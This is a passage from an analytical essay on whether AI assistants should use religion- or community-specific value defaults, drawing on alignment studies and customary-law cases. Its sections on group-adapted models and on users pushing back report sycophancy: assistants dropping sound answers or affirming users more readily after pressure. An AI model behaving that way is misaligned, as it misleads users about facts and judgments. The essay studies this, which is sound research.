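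There are two replies to Barry. One is that exemptions usually risk some harm, since an exempted motorcyclist may crack his skull and an exempted butcher's animals may suffer more, whereas an assistant can vary its tone or its examples with almost no harm to other people. The other draws on a distinction by the philosopher Peter Jones, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some burdens, like fasting, come from the religion alone, and believers should bear them. Others arise only when a religious duty conflicts with somebody else's rule. For example, the US Air Force's dress code forbade Simcha Goldman, a rabbi and officer, to wear a yarmulke, in a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1986. Liberal multiculturalists think the majority should help to bear this second kind of burden.

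A secular default places a burden of the second kind on a believer, but a much lighter one than Goldman's. Goldman could not get permission to wear his yarmulke just by asking, whereas a user can get a different answer by typing one sentence, such as "answer as a Catholic would." So premise 2 is plausible mainly for users who don't know they can do this or don't notice that they need to.

### Premise 3: settings do not cure it

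How much premise 2 matters therefore depends on how many people ever type that sentence. Plausibly, few do. In workplace pension plans, for example, many employees keep the option their employer preselected. Published research does not seem to report the equivalent figure for assistants, which is the share of users who have ever changed a setting that bears on values.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) came close to collecting it in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, and asked the ChatGPT users to copy out their custom instructions. The paper does not report how many had written any, and the number would have been hard to interpret because the survey first invited people with blank instructions to fill them in. A more recent study of people who customize chatbots, *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026), says that researchers know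 little about why users do it outside special cases such as mental health. Premise 3 therefore rests mostly on analogy.

Wang and colleagues did find that assistants' answers vary when people ask from their own accounts. When asked to name companies the user might like, the models suggested Tesla in 93 per cent of replies to the researchers' direct queries, which had no user attached, and in 35 per cent of replies to participants using their accounts. The models are now old, half of the people who started the survey didn't finish it, and some of the difference may come from instructions that the apps add for everybody. Still, personal history probably explains part of the difference. If so, a user with a year of conversations needs a community default less than premise 3 suggests, because her own history is better evidence about her than her community's norms are.

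The premise is weaker than it looks for a new user. The assistant has no history from which to learn either her preferences or her community. The company could infer her community only from her name, her language or where she lives, so assigning her to one is at least as hard as tailoring the assistant to her individually.

The best evidence on whether settings could fix the problem comes from Kadous and colleagues, who repeated their dilemmas with one added line describing the user as a practicing member of the tradition who wants to live by it. The average score rose from −0.03 to +0.40 for Catholicism and Sunni Islam, and from +0.10 to +0.55 for Eastern Christianity, Judaism and Protestantism. With the one-page guide, the two groups reached +0.71 and +0.84, so the added line produced about three-fifths of the total gain.

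The line, however, included both the user's religion and the user's wish to live by it. A company that infers that a user is Muslim from her questions about a fast has some evidence of her religion, but very little that she wants to live by it. The result is therefore better evidence for a setting that users fill in themselves than for a default that the company chooses for them.

Premise 3 still holds, but only for an unknown number of people who would want advice from within their faith but never say so, and whose assistant never asks.

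### Premise 4: the variation can stay where it is harmless

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at Google DeepMind, make the fullest case for letting communities shape AI norms in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that reasonable people with enough time and information would end up agreeing on one ethics. They think some disagreements will last and that societies hold together through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. They would therefore have designers ask how people can live together instead of which values are correct.

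One of their four design principles is "community customization", under which communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets. The developer of the underlying model would keep basic safety rules in place, and others would adapt the rest. They also argue, on practical grounds, that a designer who doesn't know whether the user is in a library or a casino has to write for the least forgiving setting, which makes the result bland. No single standard works well for both a comedy-writing assistant and technical support, because a joke that would be fine from the first would be out of place from the second.

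This supports premise 4 in general terms, but it is not quite an argument for community defaults. Leibo and colleagues want many specialized systems, which sounds more like Magisterium AI than like a general assistant that sorts its users by religion. Their example of the two assistants depends on each product's purpose, which is clear to anyone who opens it. Their longer work, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), distinguishes strangers, who follow general norms, from families and friends, whose norms develop through their shared history. On that account, an assistant that adopts a family's norms at first meeting is acting as if it already had a history with them.

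They also want assistants to know far more about a user's situation, including region, social role and cultural practices. That comes closer to a community default, and they admit it would need strong privacy protection.

The variation probably can't be confined. Leibo and colleagues concede that a community's norms often reach outsiders, and give the example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. Most questions people ask about how to live involve someone else. Advice on inheritance affects the sister who gets the smaller share, and advice on discipline affects the child. The default matters least for safe subjects, such as forms of address, food, mourning customs and which elder to approach, and more for marriage, which involves a second person. "Without harming others" also leaves out harm to the user herself, which the 19-year-old's friends would worry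 about first.

Defenders can reply that a general default also affects other people, so the fair test is whether varying the default by community adds to the harm. They can also limit the variation to choices about the user's own life and keep minimum protections in every community. With both limits, premise 4 is defensible, but only for a modest range of subjects.

A more awkward problem is that the philosophy behind the proposal conflicts with premise 4, which needs a line between matters of fact, on which everyone should get the same answer, and matters of value, on which answers may vary. Leibo and colleagues generally reject the distinction between fact and opinion because, in their view, standards of evidence are as much a product of culture as table manners are. A company that took this seriously would have no principled reason to tell every user that the Earth is four and a half billion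 years old. They answer the charge of relativism by saying that researchers can rigorously study how societies manage conflict, whatever norms each community holds. That gives a company a reason to keep the peace between communities, but only a weak reason to tell an individual user the truth. Supporters of community defaults would do better to adopt the proposal's design without its theory of knowledge.

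"Community customization" also suggests that the community does the customizing. In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) favor giving communities this power but are skeptical about how often that has happened. About 1,000 Americans helped draft a public constitution for Anthropic's models. Anthropic acknowledged that the public's constitution overlapped little with its own and, by Peter and Devlin's account, adopted one of the public's principles. A default that a company writes for a community after some consultation has a much weaker claim to be the community's own than one the community writes itself.

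### Two rivals: show several views, or ask

Even if all four premises held, community defaults would still have to do better than the alternatives. Two are serious.

One alternative is a single default that shows several views, which Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism. The woman who asks whether she must marry would get the legal, religious and secular answers together, and nobody would have to decide which community she belongs to. This default would also address much of the complaint about silence on religion, since Wingate and colleagues themselves suggest presenting religious resources as one possible path.

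The best objection to it comes from the work on the therapeutic default. According to Kadous and colleagues, presenting a binding ruling as something "some people find" helpful is part of the secular stance. For a believer who holds that a vow binds, a menu that lists keeping it as the second of four options misrepresents the vow. Designers can fix part of this by having the assistant report the claim as it stands, for instance that Catholic teaching forbids the act rather than advising against it. But putting the ruling next to its rivals still invites the reader to compare them, so a user who wants guidance without comparison will have to say so. Answers that show several views also run long, which matters when the user is frightened.

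The other alternative is for the assistant to ask before answering: "I can answer this from the legal side, from within a religious tradition, or both. Which would help?" She can choose without saying what she believes, and her choice needs to apply only to this conversation. An atheist worried about her religious parents might choose the religious answer to understand them. Knowing what the user wants to hear about is a better basis for advice than guessing who she is.

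Asking has drawbacks. Asking before every answer would be tiresome, so the assistant would have to ask only when traditions differ on the matter. Some people will not want to write anything about religion, particularly if a parent reads their phone. And a person in distress may not know which kind of answer would help.

Kadous and colleagues add that naming the user's faith gets a good first answer, but models do not always stick to it. The user pushed back once in every conversation, and the models then backed down from about one in six good first answers, even though they knew the user's faith. With the one-page guide, the three steadiest models hardly changed their answers.

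Whether giving ground is a failure depends on what the user said. One of their users must help decide about assisted death for her dying father, and the added line identifies her as a practicing Catholic. GPT-5.6 Terra first gives advice that the Church would endorse, and one of the judges scores it +1. The user then asks the model to set the faith aside and name the sensible choice. It answers in secular terms, and the score drops to −1. The user explicitly asked for this change, though it counts as a collapse by the standard of the Catechism. An assistant that refused would be holding her to a religion she had just asked to set aside for a moment. The measure of steadiness therefore doesn't distinguish a model that gives in to nagging from one that does what its user asks.

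If the user wants firm guidance, the assistant can load the guide after she says yes. A community default therefore adds almost nothing to asking, except for people who would want that default but would ignore or resent the question. The company has to choose a default for them, and one that shows several views seems a safer guess than one that assumes a faith.

### Separate moral worlds

Some people would object to community defaults even if every user welcomed them. If Catholics, Muslims and progressives each consult an assistant that reasons from their own premises, they may lose the habit of hearing anyone else's.

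Dennis Petri, who directs the International Institute for Religious Freedom, makes this objection in Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions*. He declined an invitation to help train a conservative chatbot, although he shared some of its intended views. He argues that a tool tuned to your tribe before you type a word only repeats your own bias. He wants tools that help people find out when they are wrong, which he says used to be called education, and also discipleship. He makes the same complaint about Gloo, a religious technology company whose chatbot adjusts spiritual answers to what the user already believes.

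This objection, coming from a religious writer, is a useful reminder that not all believers want assistants of their own. But Petri equates agreeing with the tribe with agreeing with the user, and the two often differ. A secular assistant told the employee who had decided to skip Friday prayers that the choice was his, whereas a faithful Muslim assistant would have told him he was wrong. A community default could disturb its users a good deal when they fall short of their community's norms. It would do much less to show them that the norms themselves might be mistaken, and Petri's objection holds on that point.

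The objection also applies beyond community defaults, to Magisterium AI and to a user who asks for a conservative answer, and few people would forbid either. Petri himself points out that anybody can get a conservative, Marxist or medieval Scholastic answer by asking in plain language, though he thinks regular users don't know this. Unlike a person who asks for one side and so knows there are others, somebody who gets it by default may take it for the whole answer.

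Abiri and Towfigh raise the democratic version of the worry. They cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that citizens need to come across ideas they did not choose, and a 2012 judgment, *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy*, in which the European Court of Human Rights called for diversity in a country's programming as a whole. A country with one assistant for each community could meet the court's standard but not Sunstein's, because the assistants could differ widely from one another without any citizen encountering that diversity.

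However, they cite both authorities against uniformity, because they fear that one model with one baseline will flatten public debate. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, goes further in *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System*, arguing that if all AI systems shared the same moral assumptions, one flaw could spread through billions of them. This argument supports having several companies with different models, but not several community defaults on top of one model, because those defaults would all share that model's flaws.

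Leibo and colleagues would say that people with different values have always lived side by side because they shared courts and parliaments. That is a reasonable answer about morals, but it depends on people also knowing roughly the same things about those courts, including what rights they have and where to go for help. A community default that changed only moral advice might not affect this common knowledge. But a default that moved a daughter's legal rights to the fifth paragraph of an answer would start to weaken it, and the daughters least likely to hear about those rights at home would lose the most.

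## How a community's norms are written down, and what is lost

The argument for community defaults rests on the assumption that a company can find out what a community's norms are. An assistant cannot start from those norms until somebody supplies a text, a dataset or an authority whose answers it can repeat. Judges and officials in states that enforced customary law, which grows out of a people's own practice, needed such a source too. They often got the norms wrong, and some of the methods that AI researchers now use go wrong in similar ways.

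### How custom became a code

British officials who wanted colonial courts to apply African custom mostly asked chiefs and older men what the custom was. Martin Chanock studied the result in what are now Malawi and Zambia in *Law, Custom and Social Order* (1985). Wage labor and migration had weakened older men's control over wives, daughters and younger men, and the family law these men described as ancient custom was partly an attempt to regain it. Chanock argues that customary law took shape under colonial rule, from African aims and British ideas about what a law should look like, rather than surviving from precolonial times.

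The officials had their own reasons to listen. In parts of southern Africa, they first tried to free women from what they saw as the tyranny of husbands and chiefs. Later, fearing that rural society was falling apart, they relied on chiefs and male elders to hold it together. The law of that period stressed the authority of men and elders and the duty of women and the young to defer to them.

This history contains three separate errors. The first was freezing custom in writing. People had argued over a custom and adjusted it for generations, but courts kept applying the written version after their practice had changed. The second was relying on one spokesman, which turned the interests of whoever answered the official's questions into law for everyone. The third was turning practice into rules. An elder who says that the bride's father receives the cattle may mean that this usually happens,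 that it ought to happen, or that he would like it to happen more often, but the written code makes it compulsory.

A record can avoid one of these errors and still make the others. A poll of every adult in a village would not depend on one spokesman, but its results would go out of date, and it would still present opinions as rules.

### Official and living customary law

South African lawyers distinguish official customary law from living customary law. The official version is written and includes statutes, earlier judgments and textbooks. The living version is what people in a community actually observe, and most of it is unwritten. Mwambene notes that the Constitutional Court acknowledged this distinction in *Bhe*, a case about inheritance. The court has also warned judges that written sources often distort the custom they describe. The 1996 constitution requires courts to apply customary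 law where it is relevant, so they have to keep finding out what that law is.

Higher courts once accepted a custom only if it was long-established, reasonable, uniform and certain. In *Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2008), the Constitutional Court rejected that test for customary law because a community that had recently changed its practice could never pass it. Courts must now consider past practice together with the community's right to change its own law, and weigh both against certainty and people's rights. In a 2019 dispute over the heir to a royal family, the North Gauteng High Court said the parties should bring evidence of the community's current practice. Radebe (2026), writing about how to teach customary law, adds that this evidence often has to be oral.

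Witnesses may disagree, as they did in the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Mayelane v Ngwenyama and Another* (2013), also reported as *MM v MN and Another*. Ms Mayelane had married Hlengani Moyana under Tsonga customary law in 1984. After he died in 2009, she learned that Ms Ngwenyama claimed to have married him in 2008. Ms Mayelane told the courts that Tsonga custom required her consent to a second marriage and that nobody had asked for it. Moyana's brother supported her under oath.

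The court called for more evidence after the hearing. Some of the new affidavits said that a first wife must consent, and others said that she need not. Some suggested that the husband could try to persuade her, or that a refusal had to be reasonable. The court found "nuance and accommodation" in them rather than contradiction.

Six of the ten judges held that Tsonga custom at the time required a husband to inform his first wife of a second marriage. Moyana had not done so, so his second marriage was invalid. These judges then developed the custom to fit the constitution, so that future marriages would need the first wife's consent. Justice Zondo thought Ms Mayelane's original evidence proved that custom required consent. The other three judges also found enough evidence to decide in her favor, and saw no need to develop the custom.

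A company that wrote a profile of Tsonga norms might have room for only one sentence on second marriages, and that sentence would contradict some of the people who swore those affidavits. The judges at least had to give reasons and publish their disagreement. A new official rule also may not change what people do. After the *Bhe* judgment struck down a customary rule of inheritance, van Niekerk, a law professor at the University of South Africa, argued that abolishing such a central rule would be a theoretical exercise that deepened the divide between official and living law.

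Judges have the most trouble turning practice into rules, because the people concerned may not think of their practice as rules. H. L. A. Hart, an English legal philosopher, held that a habit becomes a rule when members believe everyone should follow it and criticize those who don't. In *Mabena v Letsoalo* (1998), a bride's mother had negotiated and received the marriage payment, which the other side said was the father's role. When lawyers pressed the bride, she answered that customs differ and that it depends on the individual. The court accepted her account as custom, although it hardly describes a rule in Hart's sense. The court seems to have been eager to reach a result that respected women's rights.

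The anthropologist John Comaroff found a wider gap between rules and practice in 1978 among the Tshidi, a chiefdom with well-defined rules about who should succeed a chief. Judged by those rules, 80 per cent of successions were anomalies. The Tshidi still regarded the outcomes as proper custom, because their custom included bargaining over the rules. An assistant that had learned only the rules would usually have named the wrong chief.

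### Religion as a rule book

The anthropologist Webb Keane objects to AI companies treating religion as a rule book. According to Fortune, he argues that scholars have spent decades resisting the idea that a religion is a set of principles separable from the "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways its followers live. He says this idea comes from religions of scripture, which in practice means the Abrahamic ones. A company that extracts moral principles from every faith will therefore favor some traditions and distort others, especially those whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics.

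His warning affects some community defaults much more than others. A Catholic default could draw on the Catechism, which an authority wrote to set out Church teaching in numbered paragraphs. A family that keeps a household shrine and visits a temple before exams has norms too, but they may mostly concern what to do on certain days and with whom. If a company asks a representative of that tradition for its position on lying, the representative will give one, but may have worked it out for the meeting.

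Writing down a community's norms is difficult even when the community has an official text, as Catholics do. The Church teaches that contraception is wrong, and most American Catholics disagree. A default based on the Catechism would follow the Church's teaching but misrepresent most of the people it was meant for, while a default based on a survey would reflect their views but misstate the teaching. The one-page guides that greatly improved models' answers in Kadous and colleagues' test are also short written codes, and somebody had to decide what to include in them.

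Written principles are still useful despite Keane's criticism, because users ask assistants ethical questions, and an assistant that knows a tradition's stated principles will answer them better than one that knows nothing about the tradition. The criticism is strongest against treating the principles as the whole tradition, which is tempting for a company because principles are easy to collect and put in a prompt.

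### Norms taken from votes

Some researchers try to learn norms from behavior instead of asking an authority. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026), the largest test of this kind, draws on 6,919 communities on Reddit, a site where people post in topical forums and vote on each other's comments. Lin and Wei tested 17 models on its 12,149 questions.

The researchers first had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write a profile of each community. It read a forum's 50 most upvoted posts and summarized who its members think they are and what they value. It also read the top 20 comments in a thread and described their style and the positions people took. In the most compact version, each summary was three bullet points of no more than 15 words. The researchers then used a post as the question and about four real comments as the possible answers, choosing comments that differed in popularity and emotional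 tone.

To find out which answer a community preferred, they needed votes, but Reddit shows only a comment's net score. A score of 5 could mean 10 votes for and 5 against, or 100 for and 95 against. Lin and Wei estimate each comment's upvotes, *U*, from its score and from *r*, the share of upvotes on the post it answers. They then compare the comments:

Preference for comment *i* = (α + *U*ᵢ) / Σⱼ (α + *U*ⱼ)

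Here α equals *r* times a constant that smooths the estimate when there are few votes. Suppose *r*, the post's share of upvotes, is 80 per cent, and three comments have net scores of 30, 15 and 3. If each comment has the same share, they received 40, 20 and 4 upvotes. Without the smoothing, the community's estimated preferences for the three comments are 62.5, 31.25 and 6.25 per cent.

The raw scores give exactly the same percentages. If the estimate works as in this example, it cannot distinguish a comment that split the community from one that few people read, which is the problem Lin and Wei set out to solve. Votes have other faults as a record of norms. People upvote jokes and can vote in forums they don't belong to. The main forum about a strict religious group may have more former members than current ones.

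The models' best results were uneven.

| Task | Best result | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the comment the community preferred | 40.3% (DeepSeek-V3) | About 25% |
| Estimate every comment's share of support, scored on which came first | 34.5% (Grok-4) | About 25% |
| The same estimates, scored on the order of the comments (1 is perfect, −1 is reversed) | 0.17 (Grok-4) | 0 |
| Recognize the community from the votes and comments | 84.3% (GPT-4o) | Unknown, since Lin and Wei do not say how many communities the model chose from |

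When Lin and Wei hid the votes, GPT-4o kept 92 per cent of its accuracy. That means it would have been right about 78 per cent of the time from the comments alone, compared with 84 per cent with the votes, so it was mostly recognizing topics and vocabulary. A model may therefore identify a community by how its members talk but be poor at predicting which answer they would approve of. Newer and better models would probably score higher.

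Two other findings may last longer. Models did worse on communities with fewer subscribers, which a general default is also most likely to neglect. Models also did better with a sample of the community's raw conversations than with GPT-4o's summary, and better with the summary than with only the forum's basic description. The summary left out something the models could have used. Colonial officials also lost something when they condensed weeks of talk into a numbered rule, though nobody measured how much.

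### Norms taken from opinion polls

Polls avoid some of Reddit's problems because pollsters choose respondents to represent a population and ask them all the same questions. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used Pew Research Center surveys to adapt four small models to 13 groups of Americans, defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. Few of these groups are value communities, but a company could use the same methods for religious groups.

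The researchers compared three methods. The simplest added one line to the model's instructions identifying the user's group. The second trained the model on replies that argued for the group's most common answer to each survey question. The third, direct preference optimization, trained the model to prefer those replies to ones that argued for any other answer. They then tested the models on 265 new questions.

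The third method brought the models closer to every group's opinions, but it also widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups on all five dimensions. The widening was statistically significant for party, gender and marital status, but could be due to chance for education and income. Models adapted to Democrats gained 6.1 percentage points more than models adapted to Republicans. The difference was 6.3 points for women over men, and 3.6 points for people who had never married over married people. Each group within a dimension had the same amount of training data, so giving communities equal resources would not guarantee them equally good defaults. Zhao and colleagues rightly add that unequal gains are not necessarily unfair, since some groups may agree less among themselves or start further from the model's original answers.

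The training also changed how the models treated users on unrelated questions. Zhao and colleagues tested for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or honest judgment. In one test, the models responded to posts by people who described a quarrel and asked whether they were in the wrong. Other readers had decided that they were. Models adapted to Democrats affirmed these people more than the original models did, and models adapted to Republicans affirmed them less. The decrease appeared in all four models and the increase in three. In another test, the user challenged the model's answers to factual questions. The Democratic versions abandoned fewer correct answers than the originals, but the Republican versions did not.

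The Democratic versions also accepted less of the user's own account of the quarrel, so neither party's models can simply be called more flattering. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model that has learned a group's views on family duty may judge a family quarrel differently without flattering the user. They trained each version only once, and none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Still, the result is a warning to anyone who writes a community default. A company that adapts a model to a community's opinions on marriage might find that the model now gives way more or less easily when a user disputes a point of law.

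The one-line label is closest to what a company could do cheaply with a guess about a user. It barely improved the match with the group's opinions, but it changed the models' behavior on the sycophancy tests. The single line that helped so much in Kadous and colleagues' test gave more detail about the user and named a religion. Models are trained on a lot of text about what religions teach, while "Household income: Middle" gives very little information about anyone's opinions.

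### How much members disagree

Zhao and colleagues' method treats each group's most common answer as the group's view. This is the spokesman problem again, except that the method chooses the view by counting answers. Suppose 40 per cent of a community gives answer A, 35 per cent gives B and 25 per cent gives C. Training rewards A and penalizes both B and C, so it treats the views of 60 per cent of the members as mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that a model that supposedly speaks for a group carries "its plurality and not its range".

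How much this matters depends on how often members disagree. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *DVMap*, measured disagreement within countries using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about family, religion, work and politics. Their measure was entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of people who choose answer *i*. If everybody agrees, *H* is 0. An even split between two answers gives 0.69, and an even split among three gives 1.10. In the United States, nearly half the questions scored above 1.0. This overstates the disagreement somewhat, since many questions use a ten-point scale and people who choose 7 and 8 hardly differ. But it does show how little "American values" would tell an assistant about an American.

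Religion, income or occupation often predicted people's answers better than country did. This gives some support to setting defaults by community rather than by country. But it supports setting them by occupation about as well, and few people would want separate defaults for bus drivers, for example.

Zhu and colleagues tried to get around disagreement by describing people in more detail. Each profile combined 11 attributes, including country, age, religion, education and income, and the researchers discarded a profile's answers to any question on which people with that profile disagreed. But about two-thirds of respondents shared their profile with nobody, so much of the "high consensus" in the data is one person's opinion. Even on questions selected this way, the best specially trained model predicted the answer only 48.6 per cent of the time, compared with 48.5 per cent for GPT-4o without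 that training. Random guessing would score 33 per cent on a question with three possible answers and 25 per cent on one with four.

One example concerns an educated, non-religious woman in China. An untrained model predicted that she would not care much about making her parents proud, but she did. The prediction reflected a stereotype of educated unbelievers, and a community default for secular users could easily contain the same stereotype.

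People also disagree about what counts as a good answer from an assistant. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate model replies to prompts about gender on five-point scales. Raters of the same reply differed in 85.3 per cent of cases. This figure makes the disagreement look larger than it was, because a difference of one point counted, and three people choosing at random would differ 96 per cent of the time.

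Ali and colleagues measured agreement within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For ratings of toxicity, alpha was 0.33 among conservatives and 0.39 among liberals, 0.35 among white raters and 0.44 among Black raters, and 0.38 among men and among women. The groups differed on average. Men, for instance, rated replies 18 per cent less toxic than women did. But members of the same group disagreed enough that knowing a rater's group would not have helped much in predicting how that rater judged a particular reply.

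When Ali and colleagues trained models on these ratings, keeping every rater's score reduced toxic output by about 53 per cent more than using the majority's verdict did. This suggests that the minority's ratings contained information that was lost in the majority vote, although less toxic output is not the same as a faithful account of a group. A company could likewise keep disagreement in a community's profile. The woman of 19 would then read that many families in her community expect a daughter to accept the match, that others treat it as a suggestion, and that people argue about it. This would be more accurate than a single norm, and close to the general default of showing several views, except that all the views would come from inside her community.

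### Recording decisions instead of rules

Lawyers also record norms by collecting decisions. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) recommends this method to AI researchers, starting from Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, an ambulance, or an army truck that the town wants to mount as a memorial. Hart called this the "open texture" of language. Adding definitions doesn't solve the problem, because the words in them are open to the same doubts. Courts deal with it by deciding disputes one at a time, and later judges learn a little more from each decision about what the rule means.

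Training a model on principles raises the same problem. A company can train a model to respect parental authority, but the model will interpret "respect" and "authority" according to what it learned in earlier training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares the model to a judge who has a constitution but also needs precedents to apply it.

Cases might record more than a rule would of the custom that the 19-year-old woman lives under. The rule would say only that daughters should defer to their parents about marriage. The cases might include a daughter who refused a man because he drank, and whose grandfather took her side. In another, a daughter refused without giving a reason, and her father stopped paying for college. In a third, an aunt asked the other family to wait a year, and by then everyone had lost interest. From these the woman could learn which reasons her relatives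 are likely to accept, who might help her and what might happen if she refuses.

Cases also let people agree on what to do without agreeing why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", and Caputo thinks it lets people with incompatible values live under one law. In *Mayelane*, for example, all ten judges agreed that the second marriage was invalid, though they disagreed about what Tsonga custom required and whether they should change it.

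Caputo proposes a way to collect such judgments for AI. A person picks a principle, a model generates examples of how it might apply, and the person marks the examples that fit what they meant. Researchers can then look for people who chose different principles but judged the same cases the same way. Caputo had not tested the idea when he proposed it, and he expects difficulties. A model may generate mostly obvious examples, because those are the most probable. People may disagree about the higher values, and somebody must decide which earlier decisions bind later ones.

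For a small community, the model would also be inventing cases with little information about the people involved. Real cases would be better, but members would recognize each other in them.

Recording cases is a good way to avoid turning practice into rules, but a poor way to avoid the other two errors. If elders decide all the cases, the collection is still the elders' account of the custom. Decisions also go out of date, which is why South African lawyers count precedent as part of official customary law. One argument for letting judges avoid firm statements of custom is that later courts might treat a mistake as binding.

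A company could reduce both problems by asking many members, including young people and women, to judge the same cases, and by recording the date and the number who disagreed. The record might show that 24 of 40 members thought a daughter could refuse a man she disliked, and that most of the 16 who disagreed were over 50. An assistant could usefully tell the woman this if she asked what people in her community think. But a community default has to start from one of the two views, and the assistant could not learn which one from the record.

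## Who counts as a member

A company that had recorded a community's norms well would still have to decide which users to apply them to. States with personal law make a similar decision whenever somebody marries, divorces or dies. Some consult a register in which officials recorded the person's community at birth. Others accept the community's own decision, let a judge examine the person's descent or practice, or take the person's word.

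### Registration at birth

In Lebanon, officials register a newborn under the father's sect, and that entry normally decides which religious authority will later conduct the person's marriage and hear any divorce. The state recognizes 18 sects and has no civil marriage law, though it accepts civil marriages contracted abroad. An adult may change sects but must give the registry a certificate from the new one.

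Kholoud Sukkarieh, registered as a Sunni, and Nidal Darwish, registered as a Shia, wanted to marry in Lebanon without a religious ceremony. They had the registry remove their sects from their records. They relied on a 1936 decree, issued under French rule, which they read as putting people who belong to no recognized sect under civil law. They signed a marriage contract in 2012, and the interior ministry registered it in April 2013. A later minister refused other couples who tried the same thing.

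With a register, an official can look up a person's community in a minute, and nobody has to question a bride about her prayers. But the entry records her father's sect at the time of her birth, so it would be the same whether she was devout or rarely entered a mosque. A register also works badly for people who belong to no religious community, because they may have no law to marry under.

### The JFS case

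In *R (on the application of E) v Governing Body of JFS* (2009), the UK Supreme Court had to classify the test a religious authority had used to decide who was a member. JFS, a state-funded Jewish school in London, had more applicants than places and gave preference to children whom the Office of the Chief Rabbi recognized as Jewish. That office, which is Orthodox, requires the child's mother to be Jewish by descent through the female line or to have converted by Orthodox standards before the child's birth.

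M was 13 and practiced Masorti Judaism, a smaller, non-Orthodox denomination. The Chief Rabbi's office recognized his father as Jewish, but that made no difference. His mother, an Italian of Catholic origin, had converted at a non-Orthodox synagogue before he was born. Masorti, Reform and Progressive Jews recognized her conversion, but the Chief Rabbi's office did not, so the school turned M away. The school's website described some of the pupils it had admitted as "unaware of Jewish belief and practice".

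In Orthodox Judaism, being Jewish is a status that a person keeps whatever she believes, so an Orthodox school can consistently prefer a child who doesn't practice the faith to one who does. The Chief Rabbi, Jonathan Sacks, compared conversion to a Briton becoming an Italian.

The court ruled against the school by five to four. Lord Phillips, for the majority, reasoned that the school's motive was to follow religious law but its criterion was descent from a particular people, and that only the criterion counted under the Race Relations Act 1976. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, the minority thought the test was religious, since M would have qualified if his mother had completed an Orthodox conversion. Two of the four would still have ruled against the school, because it had not weighed the effect of its policy on children like M.

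The judges decided only that a school could not use the Chief Rabbi's answer to hand out places. They did not try to make M Jewish by Orthodox standards. This distinction seems right. Communities have a strong claim to say who belongs for their own purposes, and the US Supreme Court went further in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), when it left standing a tribal rule that excluded the children of women who had married outside the tribe. But an institution that uses the community's answer for another purpose, as the school did and an AI company would, has to justify that use itself.

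After losing in the Court of Appeal, JFS adopted a test of religious practice based on synagogue attendance, Jewish education and communal activity. An assistant would learn more from practice than from ancestry, because practice is at least some evidence of how a family lives. Practice is also easier to fake, since parents who want a school place can start attending synagogue.

### Self-declaration

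Borders could not separate the nations of the Habsburg empire, because Czechs, Germans and others lived in the same towns. *State and nation* (1899), by the Austrian socialist Karl Renner, proposed treating a nation somewhat like a church, as an association of persons that could run schools and cultural life for its members wherever they lived. Otto Bauer, a fellow socialist, developed the idea. The biography *Otto Bauer (1881–1938)* describes their principle as letting individuals define their own nationality, regardless of where they lived.

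From 1905, the Austrian province of Moravia kept separate registers of Czech and German voters. Many families there spoke both languages, and nationalists accused parents of choosing the wrong nation for their children. Officials accepted people's own declarations of nationality until Czechs and Germans began competing for pupils. By 1910, Austria's administrative court was letting officials look for outward signs of nationality when someone challenged a declaration.

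In New Zealand, voters of Māori descent may enroll in one of Parliament's seven Māori electorates or in a general electorate. The *Electoral (Māori Electoral Option) Legislation Act 2022* lets them change rolls at any time except in the three months before a general or local election, or before a by-election in which the change would give them a vote. Until March 2023, enrolled voters could change only during a set period every five or six years, according to the Electoral Commission's *Changes to the Māori Electoral Option*.

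The term "self-declaration" slightly overstates how much the voter decides. McPherson (2023), the commission's director of enrollment, explained in reply to an information request that the law does not allow people to self-identify as Māori in order to enroll; they must have Māori ancestry. Voters therefore make the choice themselves, but only if they are of Māori descent.

Two of New Zealand's rules are worth copying. If a voter leaves the question about descent blank, the law treats her as not Māori and puts her on the general roll, so nobody is placed in the minority's system by saying nothing. Before elections, the commission must also tell Māori voters which roll they are on and that they may change, and give them a way to do it. An assistant with community defaults could tell users once a year which defaults they have and let them switch, with almost no effort.

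Voters do use the option to switch rolls. Te Ao Māori News' *After law change, 10,000 swap rolls* (2023) reported that in two months 5,371 voters moved to the Māori roll and 4,674 left it, a net gain of only 697. *Māori Roll Movement Surges as 17,000 Voters Switch Ahead of Election* (Tukaki, 2026) reported that more than 17,000 had switched by August 2026, ahead of that year's election. If officials had assigned voters to rolls permanently, many of these people would have been on a roll they no longer wanted.

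Some of them switched for tactical reasons. Katrina Smit, interviewed in The Spinoff's *The case for Māori switching to the general roll this election*, would be happy with any left-leaning winner in her Māori electorate but cares a good deal who wins the general seat of Hutt South. The margin there in 2023 was about 1,300 votes, and some 4,400 voters on the Māori roll live within its boundaries. Smit says right-wing commentators have used her choice as an example of Māori "gaming" the system. Her choice seems legitimate, since she still has only one vote and changing rolls doesn't make her any less Māori.

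### Men who changed their law

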